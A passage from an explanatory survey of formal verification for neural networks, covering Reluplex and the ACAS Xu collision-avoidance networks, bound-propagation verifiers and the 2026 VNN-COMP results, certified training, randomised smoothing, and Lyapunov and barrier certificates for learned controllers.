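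*DeepSafe* (2017) describes the strategy as solving the linear constraints eagerly and the ReLU constraints lazily. Katz and colleagues posed eight simple questions about two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours each. Using this strategy, Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three, and four general-purpose logic solvers each answered two or none.

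Katz and colleagues proved that the method is sound and complete and that, with a suitable order of steps, it always stops. These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but for speed the program used floating-point numbers, which involve rounding. It checked the accumulated error regularly and corrected it when it grew too large, though Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

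### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It compares the aircraft's course with an intruder's and gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A wrong advisory could steer the aircraft towards the intruder, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out.

The original design looked up its advisories in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. The network gives each advisory a score, and the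 system selects the one with the lowest score.

The developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out faults between the tested points. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties:

| | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 |
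| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder just ahead, approaching | "Clear" is not the best option | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder just ahead, moving away more slowly | "Clear" is not the best option | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
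| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | false | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, last advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Ladner and colleagues report that individual checks took from seconds to days. The 50-hour proof of property 6 needed about 550,000 splits, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

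The two false properties had different causes. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable behaviour that the specification had wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear" can score badly after a turn advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

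### What the properties left open

The proofs showed that exact verification could work for networks designed for a real task, with about ten times as many units as those verified earlier. They did not show that the networks prevent collisions.

One reason is that the proofs cover narrow situations. Property 3 applies only if the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, so it would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The property also doesn't specify the direction of the turn, so a network that always turned towards the intruder would satisfy it.

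A more basic reason is that each property concerns a single advisory, whereas avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole process under the generous assumptions that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They started from states where the aircraft are dangerously close, within 500 feet horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether a normal encounter could lead there.

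To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before feeding them to the networks. They then replayed any collision course they found on the original networks, without rounding. The search usually found a genuine near-collision in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the network turned it back into it.

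Bak and Tran proved safety in a restricted case, when the system rounds its inputs and the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They found another near-collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks. These results concern the experimental networks, not the lookup table those networks were meant to replace. Katz and colleagues had proved property 3 for 42 of the same networks, and those proofs are compatible with every near-collision that Bak and Tran found.

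### Robustness and size

Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five inputs, and proofs took much longer when larger changes to the input were allowed. At one input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when no input value changes by more than 0.01, and about four hours for 0.1. At another input, it proved robustness for changes of up to 0.025 but found an adversarial example for 0.05.

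They also defined a *global* version, which requires similar outputs for any two inputs that are close together. To check it, the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it can't limit the search to a small region of inputs. Reluplex could prove this global property only for small networks.

Researchers are still extending Reluplex, for example to image-processing networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). The annual competition now allows verifiers only 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu question. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and often many thousands of units, so verifying them required less computationally demanding ways to rule out whole groups of cases at once.

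## 2018 to 2026: computing bounds to verify larger networks

A verifier can rule out a group of cases at once by computing bounds on a network's output. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and the verifier computes that the "cat" score exceeds the "dog" score by at least 0.3 for every slightly altered version of the photograph. Then none of those versions is labeled "dog". The verifier does not need to know which units are on or off, and the bound can be far from exact, because any lower bound above 0 proves the same result.

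Such a calculation is sound but incomplete. If it shows only that the difference is at least −0.2, there may be an adversarial example, or the limit may be too loose. The leading tools therefore calculate limits first and split the problem into cases only where the limits are inconclusive.

### Intervals and straight lines

The simplest limits are intervals. The absolute-value network from the previous section computes

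y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x between −1 and 1, intervals give y a range of 0 to 2, although its true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because intervals do not record how the two terms depend on each other, and in a deep network it can get looser with each layer.

Straight lines preserve the connection. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two ends. Likewise, ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Therefore

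y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel and leave the exact maximum.

For the minimum, the verifier needs a line below each of the two graphs. It can use ax for ReLU(x), with any slope a from 0 to 1, and −bx for ReLU(−x), with any b from 0 to 1. Adding these lines gives y ≥ (a − b)x.

| Slopes | Resulting bound | Lower limit for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | y ≥ x | −1 |
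| a = 1, b = 0.5 | y ≥ 0.5x | −0.5 |
| a = b | y ≥ 0 | 0 (exact) |

All three bounds are true, but the first is looser than the 0 that intervals give. Modern tools therefore search for good slopes, using the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that trains networks. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a true bound, so a poor search can make the result looser but not unsound.

CROWN, a method from 2018, extends this to whole networks. To find an upper limit on an output, it works backwards:

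1. It first needs a range for the number that each unit receives. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is always on or always off, and no approximation is necessary. The other units are *unstable*. If an unstable unit receives a number z between l and u, its upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l).
2. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. It replaces each unit with its upper line if the weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative.
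3. The result is a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier. The method repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain.
4. For each input, it picks the end of the allowed range that makes the sum larger.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly.

Some other tools, such as PyRAT and CORA, calculate with *zonotopes*. A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If x is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1, then x − x is 0, because the two copies of e cancel. Plain intervals gave −1 to 1 for the same subtraction.

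### Branch and bound

Sometimes even the best lines are too loose. Consider another small network,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)

again for x from −1 to 1. The output is 0 when x is negative and −x when x is positive, so the true maximum is 0. Intervals give an upper limit of 1. With an upper line for the first term and a lower line of slope a for the second, the bound is

y ≤ ½ + (½ − 2a)x

The best slope is a = ¼, which gives a bound of ½, so this method cannot prove that y stays below 0.1.

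Splitting on the first unit solves the problem, which could not be settled using the lines alone, by dividing it into two easy cases. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, so the second unit is on too and y = x − 2x = −x, which is at most 0. If the first unit is off, so is the second, and y = 0.

*Branch and bound* turns this into a general procedure. The verifier first calculates a bound for the whole problem. If that bound proves the specification, the verifier stops. Otherwise it picks an unstable unit, creates one branch where the unit is on and one where it is off, and calculates a bound for each. It discards every branch whose bound proves the specification and splits the others again. Many tools also run an attack that searches for a counterexample, since finding one disproves the specification and ends the procedure. For a network with few inputs, a tool can split the range of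 an input instead of the state of a unit.

Reluplex also split on units, but it ran a simplex search inside each case. Branch and bound needs only a quick bound for each branch, and a GPU can process many branches in parallel. Both methods are complete in principle for ReLU networks, but their running time is exponential in the worst case.

The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for a way of using the information from a split. Suppose a verifier has the bound y ≤ 1 − x, which limits y to at most 2 for x from −1 to 1. In a branch where x is at least 0, adding βx to the right-hand side for any β of 0 or more keeps the bound true, and β = 1 reduces the limit to 1. This method is useful because a hidden unit may combine thousands of pixels, so knowing that the unit is on does not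 give a range for any one pixel. With a single input, as in this example, the tool could shorten the range of x instead. The tool chooses each β by the same optimisation as the slopes.

According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also adds inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of unit states, and it passes some smaller networks to a conventional optimiser. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 addition that removes the parts of a branch that have already been shown to be safe. The developers reported that it more than halved the running time on one family of control problems. NeuralSAT, a rival tool, uses a technique from SAT solvers. When a combination of unit states turns out to be impossible, it records the reason and skips later branches that contain the same combination.

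### Training networks that are easier to verify

Better verifiers cannot prove a false property, and local robustness is usually false for ordinary image classifiers. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, collected ReLU networks from earlier research and checked their local robustness to changes of up to 0.012 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, three GPU-based verifiers together disproved robustness in 2,262 of 2,500 cases and proved it in 102.

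*Adversarial training* adds adversarial examples to the training data, which makes networks harder to fool but not necessarily easier to verify. *Certified training* aims to do both by calculating, for each training image, bounds on the network's scores across all slightly altered versions of the image. It usually calculates these bounds with intervals because they are fast. It then adjusts the weights to improve the worst result the bounds allow, so that the correct label scores highest even in that case.

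This can work because the difficulty of a proof depends on both the function and how the network computes it. The networks ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) and −ReLU(x) give the same output for every x, but intervals give an upper limit of 1 for the first and the exact answer, 0, for the second. Training on the bounds favours weights like those of the second. The ReluSplitter benchmark does the reverse by rewriting a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units are unstable, which makes proofs harder.

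Training a network on interval bounds alone makes it less accurate. The bounds overestimate the worst-case error, so training imposes limits that are stricter than necessary, and the network loses useful distinctions between images. Newer methods combine interval bounds with training on adversarial examples. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with one such method, MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the error on adversarial examples and the worst error that intervals allow. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, so 2/255 means two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

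| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

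Networks trained without such constraints commonly label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At radius 8/255, the certified networks label less than 58% correctly, and the verifier can certify only about a third of the images.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, which makes the networks harder to compare. At radius 2/255, the wide network appears less robust than the normal one. But if every unfinished check concerned a robust image, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the normal network, so it is unknown which network is more robust. Kaulen argued that better training has limited practical value if verifiers cannot establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

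Certified accuracy also describes only the test images. A proof about one image does not cover the next, so a user who wanted the same guarantee in operation would have to run the verifier on every new image. Even then, the network's answer could be wrong, and the verifier could not detect the error without a correct label for that image.

### The 2026 competition

Developers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers announced the 2026 results in Lisbon in July. Each question, or *instance*, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it answers "unknown" or runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost.

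Questions come in sets called benchmarks. On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others receive a proportional share, so a set of 12 questions counts as much as a set of 1,000. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions in total, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved |
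|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the questions. They included all 186 about the ACAS Xu networks, many of which took it about two seconds, whereas Reluplex had needed hours for some of the same checks.

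Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months by *vibe coding*, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write the code. They used Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including adjustable slopes and zonotopes, with its own GPU-based branch and bound. It solved 98% as many questions as the winner and more than twice as many as nnenum, an older verifier from the same laboratory. In the regular track, the organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN. However, they would not notice a false proof unless some tool found a counterexample or the answer was known in advance.

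SuperSimple's performance suggests how much splitting contributes. Kaulen wrote it as a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes, without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. Even so, finding counterexamples is evidently much easier than proving that none exist.

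The percentage of the 3,164 questions that a tool solved depends on which questions the benchmarks include, so it does not show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images. About a third of the questions, 1,080, come from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, and both leading tools solved all of them. Other benchmarks exclude easy questions by design. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs in 100 classes, omits the images that plain CROWN could verify. Of the 209 questions that α,β-CROWN left open, 199 concern the robustness of image classifiers.

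The ranking also does not show which tool is best for a particular task. König ran five verifiers that do not need a GPU on 2,500 questions about ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. Of these questions, 1,913 were solved by at least one verifier, but only 42 were solved by all five. In 2026, nnenum finished eleventh overall but tied for first on two benchmarks, one about aircraft maintenance and one about steering aircraft on the ground.

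König also pointed out that competitors see the benchmarks beforehand and adapt their tools to them, whereas most users would run a tool with its default settings. Competitors also supply many of the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track. A newcomer should expect weaker results than the team's, which show what experts can achieve with a carefully tuned tool.

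### Progress since 2025

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 of 2,699 questions. The increase to 3,164 looks like a large advance, but 549 of the additional 589 solved questions come from eight benchmarks that were not in the 2025 regular track.

On the fifteen benchmarks that had the same number of questions in both years, α,β-CROWN solved 2,525 of 2,649 questions in 2025 and 2,556 in 2026. Nearly all the change was on CIFAR-100, where the number solved rose from 129 to 160 out of 200. The images probably differed between the years, because VNN-COMP benchmarks are supposed to generate their questions from a random seed, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a change. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the kind of network most like today's language models, α,β-CROWN solved 125 of 200 questions in 2025 and 123 in 2026.

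Over the year, α,β-CROWN improved clearly on one hard benchmark and changed little elsewhere, partly because it had already solved every question on many of the others. The field of competing tools changed more. In 2025 the runner-up, NeuralSAT, solved 2,437 questions, and Kaulen and colleagues noted that the best tools were converging on the same design, which combines GPU-based linear bounds with branch and bound. A year later, two people with an AI system could use that design to build a close competitor within months.

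### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16, but it left unresolved more than a third of the specifications for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528, of which some questions vary only one pixel | 18 of 18 |
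| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The specifications explain much of this. Those for VGG-16 allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel can change, the proof covers a tiny set of inputs, and most units in the first layers receive exactly the same values as before, because each depends on only a small patch of the image. The ranges in later layers also tend to stay narrow, so few units are unstable and the verifier has little to split, even in a network this large.

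The difficulty of verifying a ReLU network depends mainly on how many units are unstable over the allowed inputs and how strongly those units affect the result. The number of unstable units grows with the size of the permitted input changes, and certified training can reduce it. Vision transformers are harder to verify because they also multiply computed values together and use curved functions, and straight lines fit these operations less well than they fit a ReLU. The benchmark's designers had already made these transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The two networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

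A statement that someone has "verified a network with 138 million parameters" therefore means little without the set of inputs and the property.

### Beyond small pixel changes

Most of the questions about images concern changes of 1/255 or 2/255 in each pixel value. Critics object that people fear other failures, since a self-driving car is more likely to meet fog, glare or an unusual vehicle than an attacker who can adjust every pixel by 1/255. Even moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along the edge of an object by far more than 2/255, so a proof of local robustness does not cover that shift.

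One answer is that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. A classifier that changes its answer when nobody can see a difference in the input has a defect that an attacker might exploit. König adds that most verification tasks can be translated into questions about local robustness, so faster methods for robustness should help with other properties too. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a robust network is safe in fog. Verifying that would require a different specification.

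Several benchmarks do this. In one, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and a classifier labels them. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks whether the label stays correct across a range of slants. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 questions, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. A slant can change many pixels by a large amount, so this covers changes that a small radius would exclude. But the proofs apply only to images that the generative network can produce, so they don't cover real slanted handwriting that looks different.

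Other benchmarks use knowledge about the task:

- A *learned index* is a network that predicts where a database stores a record. The right position is known, so the specification can limit the prediction error directly.
- Another network predicts settings for a power grid. The specification limits how far the prediction may violate physical laws and operating limits, such as the capacity of a line.
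- A third network estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. One kind of specification requires *monotonicity*: when certain readings move in a given direction, the estimate must not move the wrong way.

α,β-CROWN solved all the questions in the first and third of these benchmarks and 68 of 69 in the second. These properties are closer to what users want, although some still cover very small ranges. A benchmark about indoor robots, for example, considers real movements of the camera, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

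The language for writing specifications was an obstacle. VNN-LIB 1.0, the format that the competition used for years, could not express trigonometric functions, so the power-grid benchmark built the physical formulas into the network. The learned-index benchmark went further because the verifiers could not easily handle the original system's choice between several networks. It replaced them all with one larger network trained for the purpose, and proofs about that network do not apply to the original system.

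Daggitt (2026) points out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the old format did not precisely define what a specification meant. It also relied on ONNX, a separate file format for networks whose meaning is informal and keeps changing. If a specification's meaning is unclear, so is what a proof of it establishes. The new version therefore defines its grammar and meaning exactly. It also sets out the minimum that any network format must define, which makes the language independent of any one version of ONNX.

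VNN-LIB 2.0 can also refer to several networks, or to the same network more than once. General monotonicity needs this, because it compares the outputs for two different inputs:

for all x and x′, if x ≤ x′ then N(x) ≤ N(x′)

In 2026 the competition included checks of ACAS Xu networks against 50 monotonicity properties that only the new format could express. All 50 properties were false, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. A verifier cannot determine whether an advisory system should be monotonic in that way, which is a question for aviation experts.

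Better specifications alone do not produce better networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes training and verification as two parallel processes. Developers can train a network towards many kinds of properties, but they usually state the property informally for training and formally for the verifier. If the two versions differ, the network may learn one and fail the check for the other.

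A good specification is also useless if the verifier runs out of time. For larger image classifiers, researchers began in 2019 to accept guarantees with a small, known chance of being wrong.

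## 2019 to 2026: probabilistic certificates, and proofs for learned controllers

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee about a new classifier built from the network, not about the network itself. To classify a photograph, a program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the majority answer. This procedure is called the *smoothed* classifier. A slightly altered photograph produces almost the same collection of noisy copies, so the vote cannot change much. Earlier researchers had proved loose limits on how much it can change, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the exact limit in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

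### The certified radius

Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image within a distance of

R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB))

Here F is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A normally distributed value has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so F(0.9) is about 1.28. F(0.1) is about −1.28. If s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

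The proof is based on the worst network that would give these probabilities. For a shift in a given direction, this network has a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the shift. With pA = 0.9, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the photograph. A shift that large ties the vote. Any other network with the same probabilities tolerates a shift at least as large. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it holds for any design and size. Nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone, because they don't rule out the worst network.

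The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas the previous section limited the change to each pixel value. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, or of 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels. Changing all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet photograph by one step gives a distance of about 1.5, so a certificate with radius 0.64 does not cover that change.

### Confidence and cost

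Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then used 100,000 new noisy copies to calculate a lower limit for pA that is correct with 99.9% confidence, and took 1 minus this limit as the upper limit for pB.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius in the example falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius falls to about 0.55. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the program can't certify a radius above about 3.8 times s, so larger radii need more copies.

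The theorem is exact, but its premise is a statistical estimate, so each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Across 1,000 certified images, that means at most one false certificate on average.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019. Classifying it without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program gave no answer for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can also cause this by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified region. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the network without the noise has no guarantee.

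### Progress on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-resolution photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of their test photographs at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3.

Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so the 2019 team trained theirs on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead put a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, in front of a standard classifier. The theorem still applies because the two models together can be treated as one network. Carlini's team reached 71% at radius 0.5 without retraining either model.

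The denoiser sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and leaves a distorted picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore trained the classifier on especially harmful distortions. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they certified 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at radius 1 and 29% at radius 3. Their two models have 639 million parameters in total, more than four times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The small sample leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way at radius 0.5, so the gain over 71% could be chance, although the gain over 2019 is clear.

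The computation required is still the main practical obstacle. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that one diffusion-based method needed 52 minutes for a single photograph. They trained one network to act as both denoiser and classifier. It needed 85 times less computation on average than earlier diffusion-based methods and certified more images.

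Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing still typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. They replace most of these runs with samples from a linear approximation of how the network responds to noise, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The guarantee for the real network therefore also depends on how accurate the approximation is.

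*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by building networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. If such a network answers "yes" when its output is positive and "no" otherwise, and the output is 0.8, then no change to the input smaller than 0.8 can reverse the answer. A single run therefore gives a certificate with no statistical uncertainty. The largest model has two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1, against 64% for the best smoothing result above. Even without an attack, it labelled only 41% correctly. Certificates without statistical uncertainty are therefore possible at this scale, but the networks that provide them are currently much less accurate.

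### How a smoothing certificate can be false

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a case in which a program using ordinary rounded numbers certified a radius of 1.26, although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10 images. Their corrected procedure is about as fast and gave very similar radii on the classifiers they tested.

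Another mistake is to discard some of the votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example with a single number as input and s = 1. The network labels negative numbers "left" and positive numbers "right", and a filter discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1, where the network is not confident. For the input −0.1, about 58% of the remaining copies vote "left". Putting 58% and 42% into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the filtered vote labels the input 0.01 "right", even though it is only 0.11 away.

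The formula needs each label's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones. These shares are about 18.4% and 13.6%, and give a radius of 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. A programmer could easily make the mistake of dividing by the number of remaining copies, because this changes the size of each share but not which label wins.

Smoothing is designed for classification, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out, because it counts the outputs for the copies as votes among a fixed set of labels. Researchers have adapted it to text, and a later section describes the results. A network that controls a machine raises a different problem, because its safety depends on a long series of outputs.

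### Lyapunov functions

A learned controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action, which changes the state it reads next. The near-collisions of the ACAS Xu networks showed that proofs about single decisions do not establish which states the machine will reach after a series of them.

In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove that a system settles at a target without calculating its path. The method needs a function V of the state that is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory until the system reaches the target, roughly like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl with friction. If V is continuous and keeps falling throughout a closed, bounded region that the system cannot leave, the system must settle at the target.

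Consider a cart on a rail, x metres from its target. At each step, the controller moves it by

u(x) = −½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x)

This always halves the distance. For V we can use the absolute-value network from the earlier sections, so V is simply the distance to the target. To check the condition with a neural network verifier, we join everything into one larger network:

1. The controller computes u from x.
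2. An extra layer represents the *dynamics*, the equation for how the cart moves: x′ = x + u.
3. Two copies of V compute V(x) and V(x′).
4. The output is D = V(x) − V(x′), the amount by which V falls in one step.

The specification requires D, which here equals |x|/2, to be positive for every x from −1 to 1 except near the target. D is 0 at the target, so we exclude distances below 0.01, and outside that zone D is at least 0.005. This proves that a cart starting anywhere in the range comes within a centimetre of the target, but the cart's behaviour within that centimetre needs a separate argument.

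The cart can't leave the checked range, because its distance only shrinks. With two or more state variables, V might fall while the state moves out of the region the verifier checked. The guarantee therefore covers only starting states with V below some level c, chosen so that every state with V below c lies inside the checked region. These starting states are part of the target's *region of attraction*.

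In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from the British research agency ARIA, Ammann calls Lyapunov functions the standard example of a certificate that is much easier to check than to find. A Lyapunov function V can itself be a trained network, and nobody has to trust the training, because a bad V fails the check and gives no false guarantee. A failed check does not prove that the controller is unstable, though, since a different V might work.

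### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. It is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B is 0 or less in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- No step leads from a state where B is 0 or less to one where it is positive.

Suppose the cart starts within 1 metre of the target and would hit a wall if it moved more than 2 metres away. Let B be |x| − 1.5, which is negative at every starting point and positive at the wall. If |x| is at most 1.5, the next distance is at most 0.75, so the third condition also holds and the cart never reaches the wall. The model checker's proof for the valve used the same argument with a set of three states that no run could leave, but the set where B is at most 0 contains infinitely many states.

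Like the valve's safety property, this does not guarantee progress, since a cart that never moved would also satisfy the three conditions.

### Benchmarks for certificates

The competition that Ladner and colleagues organise includes benchmarks for both kinds of question. In LSNC (Lyapunov-stable neural control), verifiers check Lyapunov conditions. The *cersyve* benchmark covers learned safety certificates, which serve the same purpose as barrier functions, for systems with only a few state variables. The joined networks are small, but real dynamics often contain sines and products of variables, which are harder to bound than a ReLU.

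A controller trained only to perform well may have no certificate that a verifier can confirm. Earlier methods searched for counterexamples during training and added them to the data. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi and Li (2024) instead train on the bounds that the verifier will later compute, as certified training does for image classifiers. During training, they also split the difficult parts of the state space into smaller pieces, which the verifier then reuses. The resulting controllers were faster to verify and had larger regions of attraction.

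### The 2026 closed-loop competition

A *reachability* tool needs no certificate. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's outputs for those states, and uses the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in a moment later. It repeats this until a time limit. If none of the calculated sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period, whereas a Lyapunov or barrier proof has no time limit.

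*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 benchmarks. The event is a "friendly competition" and is deliberately unranked. The table gives some of the results, with the time each tool took.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead brakes | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
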